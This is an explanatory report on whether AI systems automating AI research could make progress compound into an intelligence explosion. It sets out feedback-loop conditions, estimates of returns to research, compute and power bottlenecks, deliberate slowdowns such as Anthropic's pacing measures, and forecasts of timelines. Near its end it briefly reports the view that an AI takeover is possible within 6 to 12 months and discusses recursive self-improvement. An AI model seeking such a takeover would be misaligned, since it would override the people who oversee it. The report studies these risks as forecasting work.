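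If β is 0.5, growth gets 7 per cent faster after each doubling when λ is 0.6, and 7 per cent slower when λ is 0.4. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes a year.

| Doubling | AI does the research, λ = 0.6 | AI does the research, λ = 0.4 | Constant human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12 |
| 2nd | 11.2 | 12.9 | 17 |
| 3rd | 10.4 | 13.8 | 24 |
| 4th | 9.7 | 14.8 | 34 |
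| 5th | 9.1 | 15.8 | 48 |
| 6th | 8.5 | 17.0 | 68 |
| 7th | 7.9 | 18.2 | 96 |
| 8th | 7.4 | 19.5 | 136 |
| 9th | 6.9 | 20.9 | 192 |
| 10th | 6.4 | 22.4 | 272 |
| Total | 7.5 years | 13.9 years | 75 years |

After ten doublings, algorithms are about 1,000 times as efficient in every column. With a λ of 0.6, growth is by then twice as fast as it was at the start, and with 0.4 it is half as fast. But the two cases are hard to tell apart early on, because they reach the third doubling only five months apart.

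When λ is 0.6, the doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 15 years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which ability becomes infinite in finite time. Real algorithms must reach some limit first, so the equation can describe the start of an explosion but not its end.

### The condition for acceleration

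In practice, AI does only part of the research, and a more efficient algorithm speeds up research only by producing a more able model. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the effect into steps. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency increases research effort by q per cent. Then R grows as A^q, growth is proportional to A^(λq−β), and progress accelerates if (λ/β) × q is greater than 1. Since q depends on how much efficiency adds to ability and how much ability adds to research, the condition becomes

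return to research × research effort's response to ability × ability's response to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Each of the last two terms is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. Measuring ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes both terms easier to interpret.

For the return to research, Cunningham and colleagues use the fact that, when growth is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both have been tripling every year, which gives a return of 1. For ability's response to efficiency, they use the gain of 6.5 ECI points per log unit of training computation, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more computation. The condition is then

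1 × x × 6.5 > 1

where x is the proportional increase in research effort from one ECI point. It must be greater than 0.154, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so in this model Anthropic would meet the condition if changing from one to the other made its research 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate x, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift. That makes x = ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9 per cent per point. The product is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. For the product to reach 1, the uplift over those 16 points would have had to be almost twelvefold.

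A product below 1 can still make progress much faster. Suppose new staff and chips bring one unit of progress, and each unit brings another 0.56 through AI's help with research. That 0.56 brings another 0.31, which brings 0.18, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 units, so in the model progress would settle at about 2.3 times its pace without AI's help. It would stay at that pace while staff and chips kept growing at their usual rate, and slow down if that growth stopped.

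### How weak are the inputs?

Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about how ability affects research. The fourfold uplift is probably too high. It also came from users of Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. The uplift measures researchers' productivity, but research effort also includes experimental compute. If labour counts for half of research effort, a fourfold uplift only doubles the total, and the product falls to 0.28.

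Another way to estimate x is from research spending. A more able model can replace several copies of a weaker one, and older data suggest that gaining one ECI point is equivalent to running 15 to 30 per cent more copies. Multiplying this percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running AI gives x, if companies divide their budgets efficiently. For x to reach 15 per cent, that share would have to be at least half, even at the higher value. Companies don't publish the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments.

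The return to research is also very uncertain. Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building leading ones. If research effort triples every year, these estimates imply returns of 0.37 and 2.1. With the other inputs unchanged, the product would range from 0.21 to 1.18, so this disputed number alone could reverse the conclusion.

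A controlled experiment could measure x directly. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script that gives a model further training. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the stronger Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The same speedup across all research would meet the 15 per cent threshold only if the two models were less than about four ECI points apart. But AI is especially good at tasks like speeding up a script, so the average effect on research is probably smaller.

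### Does METR's November finding change the answer?

Two months after this calibration, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which suggests an uplift of more than fourfold. Cotra inferred about tenfold, and some of Anthropic's staff reported twelvefold. Over the same 16 points, a tenfold uplift would make the product 0.94, and a twelvefold uplift would make it 1.01.

But the staff who gave those answers in October were using newer models, which had gained more than 16 points. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the recent trend in Anthropic's own index at 29 points a year. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* warns that scores on Anthropic's index aren't directly comparable with the public ones, so we can't use that figure directly. If the true gain were 25 points, even a twelvefold uplift would give a product of only 0.65.

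We can also check the product against the pace of progress. If the pace settles at 1/(1 − product) times its level without AI, a doubling implies a product of 0.5. METR's plausible range, from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, corresponds to products from 0.23 to 0.67. We would therefore expect a doubled pace from a loop well short of the threshold. These figures assume that the pace has already settled. If it is still rising, the product is higher.

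METR's finding makes a product of around one half more believable because it rests on the models' measured progress as well as a staff survey, but it doesn't show that the threshold has been crossed.

The product may also be rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over two years can hide a stronger effect at the end. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that each recent ECI point has added more uplift than the one before. They read METR's report as implying that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, and they also considered a figure of 1.2 for May. By the same formula, the product would have risen from 0.17 to 0.41 in six months. Two and a half more increases of that size would take it past 1, but two uncertain estimates are weak evidence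 of a trend.

### Other estimates of the return to research

Economists have tried to measure the return to research in many fields. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes how much the estimates depend on the measures used. Studies have measured effort in dollars or researchers, and results in patents or productivity. Earlier reviews found that adding researchers had strongly diminishing returns, while ideas became harder to find only slowly.

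The best-known estimate for AI is from Eth and Davidson (2025). In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, they asked what would happen once AI could do all AI research, and put the return between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden (2025) then studied how fast and how large such an explosion would be. Ho and Whitfill (2025) made separate estimates for language models and computer vision. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects these results and adds a new one.

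| Source | Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

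Even the same study can support different conclusions. Tadepalli uses Erdil and colleagues' figure of 0.83 for chess, while *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 1.25 to summarise their results across several kinds of software.

The pace of progress varies widely across these ranges. Suppose AI does all the research, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year. With Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 1.2, ten doublings take 7.5 years, as in the table of doublings. The same ten doublings take 3.7 years at the top of their range and about 590 years at the bottom. The size of the explosion would depend on how many doublings are possible before algorithms reach their limits, which nobody knows.

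A return above 1 is enough for gains to compound only if research effort rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, as it would with full automation. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency increases research effort by only 0.56 per cent, so the return would have to exceed about 1.8, and only the central estimate for language models does.

The estimates may also be too high because many improvements work best in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a new network design that saves 10 per cent in a small run but makes a far larger one four times as efficient. If a company compares old and new methods at today's scale, it credits the whole fourfold gain to the algorithm, even though much of it depended on having more chips. Such gains would shrink if computing power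 were held fixed. Davidson accepts this, but thinks that companies measure progress every few months, when the scale has changed too little to distort the result much. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected to have more chips. If their computing power were fixed, they might look for methods that don't need more of it.

### More researchers or better ones

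Jones's model treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since no number of first-year students could match an outstanding AI researcher. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that all need doing. AI can improve by taking on more of the tasks, which he calls capability, or by doing more work per chip on the tasks it can already do, which he calls efficiency.

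Progress accelerates only if AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do both increase fast enough. Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and people must do the rest. However efficient AI becomes at its share, the human share eventually limits total progress. If AI instead learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work, which leaves less AI effort for each task.

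Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given how the lengths of METR's test tasks are distributed, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the improvement due to more training compute, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Each must exceed 1 for the gains to compound.

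Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress affected the result more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined. In the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, the two conditions never held together, while in the fastest fifth they did so 85 per cent of the time.

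Tadepalli measures research effort by growth in staff, about 2.4-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues also count chips and use threefold growth, which would lower the return for efficiency from 1.07 to 0.84. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training. If there were too little for either, meeting both conditions would not be enough for the gains to compound.

### Revenue that buys more chips

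The discussion so far has assumed fixed computing power, but better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help produce better models. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* treats this investment as a second factor countering diminishing returns, alongside research done by AI.

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) worked out when several such loops accelerate together. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, the method starts with a grid of elasticities, which show how 1 per cent more of each input affects the rate at which every input grows. Progress accelerates if the grid's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the loops, is greater than 1.

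Two feedback loops can produce accelerating growth together even if each is too weak to do so alone. Suppose 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.8 per cent and chip purchases by 0.3 per cent, and 1 per cent more chips speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.3 per cent and chip purchases by 0.6 per cent. With either loop alone, growth would slow, because 0.8 and 0.6 are both less than 1. But the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of all four numbers is 1.02, just above 1, so with both loops growth would accelerate slightly.

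Cunningham and colleagues haven't yet calibrated this version, but we can do so roughly from their other figures. If the software loop contributes 0.56, the revenue loop has to contribute 0.44 to bring the total to 1. Each ECI point would then have to raise a company's chip budget by 0.44/6.5, or about 7 per cent.

According to Todd, the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and training compute grows four- to fivefold, models gain about 17 points a year. On those assumptions, each point corresponds to a 7 per cent increase in revenue in 2024 and 10 per cent in 2025.

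Taken at face value, these figures would put the combined loops at or above the threshold. But the calculation attributes all revenue growth to better models, although some of it came from customers finding uses for existing models. It also assumes that chip makers can fill every order without raising prices. Investors still provide most of the companies' money, so budgets depend on investors' expectations as well as on sales. This loop would compound much more slowly than one that needs only new software.

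The same loop looks much weaker across the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

### Acceleration only in easily checked skills

AI could get better at AI research at an accelerating rate without doing the same in other work. The loop needs only the skills that help improve algorithms, such as writing and testing code. Cunningham and colleagues call these skills "narrow capabilities" and distinguish them from the "broad capabilities" that matter to the rest of the economy.

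Suppose algorithmic progress speeds up by 7 per cent with each doubling of efficiency, as in the accelerating case above, but each doubling adds 10 per cent less to a model's broad abilities than the last. Progress in those abilities then slows by about 3.5 per cent per doubling, even as algorithmic progress accelerates. This could happen if broad abilities depend on data that better algorithms can't replace, such as records of how people handle long and unusual projects.

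There is some evidence of a gap like this. METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers only well-specified tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard the group expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons predicted from ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

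A large gap in level doesn't prove that broad abilities are improving more slowly. However, Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted. That is closer to what we would expect from a narrow acceleration, though the record covers only four months at one company. The messy work inside these companies also includes AI research, so if models improve slowly at that work, the loop may be weaker than benchmarks suggest.

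Progress on narrow tasks could also spread to other skills. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to raise benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to update its weights during use. Either could quickly improve skills for which data is scarce.

### Spurts that run out

Progress can also accelerate for a while and then slow down because AI improves only one part of a larger process. If half the computation in training goes to work that AI can make more efficient, and the other half to work that it can't improve, AI can't reduce the total by more than half.

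| Efficiency of the part AI improves | Computation still needed | Overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 100% | 1.00 times |
| 2 times | 75% | 1.33 times |
| 4 times | 62.5% | 1.60 times |
| 8 times | 56.3% | 1.78 times |
| 16 times | 53.1% | 1.88 times |
| Unlimited | 50% | 2.00 times |

The first doubling makes training 33 per cent more efficient overall, but the fourth adds only 6 per cent. Someone who measured the loop during the first doubling could find that it met the condition for acceleration and wrongly conclude that the acceleration would continue. The elasticities in the condition fall as the unimproved part of training comes to dominate.

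METR found that AI agents working on the NanoGPT speedrun made their first speedups cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of computing per attempt. Interviews with contributors suggested that human labour cost about $2,500 for each further 1 per cent improvement. Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare the agents' progress to picking apples. An agent quickly takes all the fruit within its reach, and spending more on the same agent doesn't extend that reach.

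This also weakens another possible loop, in which better algorithms let models run on less compute, so a company can run more AI researchers on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could push the whole system past the threshold even if the main loop fell short. But running more agents adds little if the extra ones soon stop finding anything.

A more capable model can make improvements that its predecessor could not, so each release may start a new burst of progress that ends when the easy gains run out. For these bursts to become a lasting acceleration, each model would have to make enough further improvements possible that its successor took less time to produce than it did. Some of those improvements would have to be in parts of the work that AI could not previously improve.

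## What could slow the loop, and what do forecasters expect?

AI's help with research may not lead to ever faster progress if companies lack the computing power to test new ideas, if new methods show benefits only in larger training runs, if chips and electricity arrive too slowly, or if people decide to slow down. According to the available models, the voluntary delays proposed so far would set progress back by days to months, while slower growth in computing power could set it back by years. Forecasts for the most capable AI are more than two decades apart, mainly because forecasters disagree about whether automating AI research would quickly produce AI that outperforms experts in every other field.

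### Experiments that extra researchers can't replace

A company that suddenly gained a million AI researchers would still have to test their ideas on the chips it had. It could partly make up for the limited computing power by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. With fixed computing power, adding researchers can keep increasing total research effort if σ is 1 or more, but research effort approaches a ceiling if σ is below 1.

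Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the price of computing power and training compute. Their method relies on the fact that companies buy more of whatever becomes cheaper:

compute per researcher = constant × (wage / price of compute)^σ

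One estimate puts σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, at about 2.58. At that value, a company would use about six times as much compute per researcher if the price of compute halved, which implies that the two can easily replace each other.

Their second model assumes that useful experiments must grow with the leading models, so it counts how many experiments near the size of a leading model a company can run. This number is proportional to the company's research compute divided by its training compute. With this model, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments. Progress could then accelerate on fixed hardware only if ideas became easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider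 implausible.

Both estimates are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, so one of the second model's two inputs never varies. They acknowledge that this model's estimate "could be badly wrong". The first estimate depends on how they calculate the price of compute, and one alternative method lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 would make the inputs complements instead of substitutes.

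Crossing that line matters less than it might seem. The table shows how much research effort would grow if only the number of researchers increased, assuming researchers and compute start with equal weight.

| σ | 10 times as many researchers | 100 times as many | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 1 times | 1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.89 | 2.9 times | 7.2 times | about 270 times |
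| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times | no ceiling |

With a σ of 0.89, progress could speed up enormously before reaching its ceiling. With a σ of 0.5, multiplying the number of researchers by ten already brings most of the possible gain.

METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, which is evidence against the lowest values. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that a twofold speedup from extra labour rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but not a bottleneck that takes effect later, which Davidson always found more plausible. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis.

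Tadepalli (2026, *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*) questions whether extra labour caused the speedup. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's model, twice the expected amount of experimental compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli therefore expects experimental compute to explain about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI's help does. If so, the speedup is weaker evidence that labour can replace experiments, because labour and experimental compute both increased.

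Tadepalli also tests the high estimates of uplift by asking how much compute researchers would give up to keep their AI. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 91 per cent of its experimental compute to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its staff a similar question, and the median researcher would give up only 30 per cent of the team's compute to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3. The figure comes from a different company and understates AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 was already useful, but it makes a sevenfold uplift harder to believe.

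### Methods that need larger training runs

Computing power also affects how much a new method helps. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace this gain by removing improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the tested improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap.

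They then compared transformers and LSTMs of different sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. If this trend extends to the large training runs of 2023, switching from an LSTM to an early transformer gives a 352-fold gain. A better balance between network size and the amount of training data adds another factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. Changes that help equally at every scale contribute only a factor of 2.6. Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of that on a logarithmic scale.

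Efficiency can therefore appear to improve every year without any new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of identical modern transformers trained with more and more compute. Their efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but doesn't rise at all when compared with ordinary transformers.

If computing power stopped growing, that apparent progress would stop too. Companies would keep the gains they already had, but improvements that don't depend on larger training runs have been much smaller. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for a very small training run, algorithms improved only about 20-fold over the same 11 years. That is 31 per cent a year, compared with 110 per cent a year for runs that grew along with the leading models. Researchers might also overlook a method that would be far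 better at ten times today's scale, because it can look ordinary, or even worse, in the largest test they can run.

The evidence has large gaps. Gundlach and colleagues' biggest model had 29 million weights, so their figures for 2023 extrapolate far beyond the models they tested. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which have driven much of the recent progress. One estimate they cite is that switching to reasoning models helped as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would. Nobody has shown how much of that gain would remain if computing power were fixed.

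### Slower growth in chips and power

Computing power is still growing, but more slowly than before. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster, largely because newer chips do this work better. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), Epoch AI reports 4.6-fold growth in the year to mid-2026 but expects that pace to slow.

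Electricity limits how many chips a company can use in one place. The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, Colossus 2, had an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Quadrupling its computing capacity every year with the same chips would require 3.8 gigawatts after one year and 15 after two. More efficient chips reduce the power required, and companies can spread some work across several sites, but new power supplies and buildings still take time to build.

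Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled how much slower compute growth could delay AI progress. They measure progress by METR's time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate. In their model, the horizon grows through more training compute and better algorithms, and algorithms improve only through more experimental compute. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, so does the horizon.

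They checked one part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same methods at several sizes. A single relationship between compute and time horizon fitted both families fairly well, though gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, to estimate that AI would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80 per cent success rate, the delay would be seven years.

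However, the model assumes that extra labour, from people or AI, can't speed up algorithmic progress. This rules out acceleration from software alone, so the delays apply only if AI researchers can't compensate for slower growth in chips.

Growth in chip sales has slowed from sixfold to 2.5-fold, which cuts the exponential rate roughly in half, but growth in time horizons hasn't slowed so far. Time horizons have grown faster since 2023 than they did from 2019 to 2025 as a whole, when they doubled every seven months. This doesn't refute the model, because a leading company can increase its own compute faster than the industry does by buying a larger share of the chips, though it can't do so indefinitely. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who are among the forecasters expecting the fastest progress, also expected growth in training compute and staff to slow.

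### Choosing to slow down

Companies and governments could also slow AI development on purpose. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, while smaller-scale research continued.

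The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of this delay. Its median estimate, reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), is that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two to three days later, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimated effect is small, probably mainly because research continues during the delay, so the postponed run can start with better methods.

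Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei suggests that legislation could require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If this requirement began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model, Lifland's estimates would rise to about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work.

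The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a critical level of ability, so the waits would total 84 days. Lifland's estimates are lower, perhaps because the previous model can continue the research during each wait.

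A longer delay would need stronger measures. Lifland favours limits on the computing power companies use for AI research, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, such a long slowdown would probably require an international agreement. Amodei puts less weight on such an agreement and believes careful choices can make the risks very small.

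### What the forecasts predict

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast more than any other group covered here. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a small further change. METR then reported on Anthropic, and by November Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A company with access to such a system would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers without AI.

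Their methods give somewhat different dates. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extending the uplift that Anthropic's staff report gives mid-2028. A third method keeps only the runs of their earlier model in which AI has already made progress 1.7 times as fast, and gives February 2027. These methods aren't independent, because most rely on recent data from Anthropic. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the model put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4 per cent, and they have no firm explanation for the error.

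The first two methods don't assume that progress will accelerate any further, so the forecast for automated AI research doesn't depend on solving every bottleneck described above. The accompanying forecast depends on much more. It gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Cotra extrapolates from the same METR report that if the acceleration compounds, it would lead to superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive and gives it no probability. It also holds only if AI's help keeps growing, because the number of human researchers is rising only at its old rate and ideas are getting harder to find.

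Other forecasters expect a longer wait or predict a different event. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60 per cent chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20 per cent, but gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Both of Erdil's forecasts come from a November debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

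The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The table compares their forecasts, from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | What the event requires |
|---|---|---|---|
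| Lifland and colleagues | A company would choose AI researchers over the best human ones | Likely in 2027 | AI takes over the remaining research work, and nobody deliberately slows it much |
| Jack Clark | AI can build its own successor | 60% by the end of 2028 | AI takes over the remaining research work |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Automated research quickly improves skills in other fields |
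| Cotra | Superintelligence | Within a year, if acceleration compounds | AI's help keeps growing without meeting a serious bottleneck |
| Ege Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | Gains compound quickly and extend to every field |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | AI can do the remaining human work |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens this century | AI becomes highly skilled in every such occupation |

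The two forecasts about automating AI research are fairly close, but those for AI that surpasses people across most kinds of work range from 2027 to 2050. Timing may explain part of this gap, because the institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before METR's report and the mathematical proofs of the autumn. However, the panel gave much later dates than the AI Futures Project even though it was asked about a lower bar, the 90th percentile of professionals instead of the top experts.

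Tadepalli says the main disagreement is about the step from automated AI research to broad superhuman ability. The AI Futures Project treats this step as another research milestone, which superhuman researchers should reach quickly. Sceptics think outside obstacles will slow it, such as the need to collect data in fields other than AI. Cotra and Narayanan discuss one such obstacle in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. A system that drives cars or books travel has to fail in real use before it can learn from those failures, and a faster algorithm doesn't make them happen sooner. People may also be reluctant to use the system while it still makes mistakes. METR's report measures progress in AI research, so it provides little evidence about the step to broad superhuman ability.

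If AI automates AI research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project forecasts, but then takes ten years instead of a few months to surpass experts at virtually everything, it will do so in 2037. That is close to Erdil's date for full automation, even though the forecast for AI research is unchanged. A 60- to 90-day waiting period would delay the date by a few months, and the compute slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues modelled would delay AI's ability to do month-long tasks by four to seven years.

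The computing bottleneck is part of this disagreement, because automated researchers would need large experiments to extend AI's abilities to other fields. But some people who accept rapid progress disagree about its timing. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, while Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.
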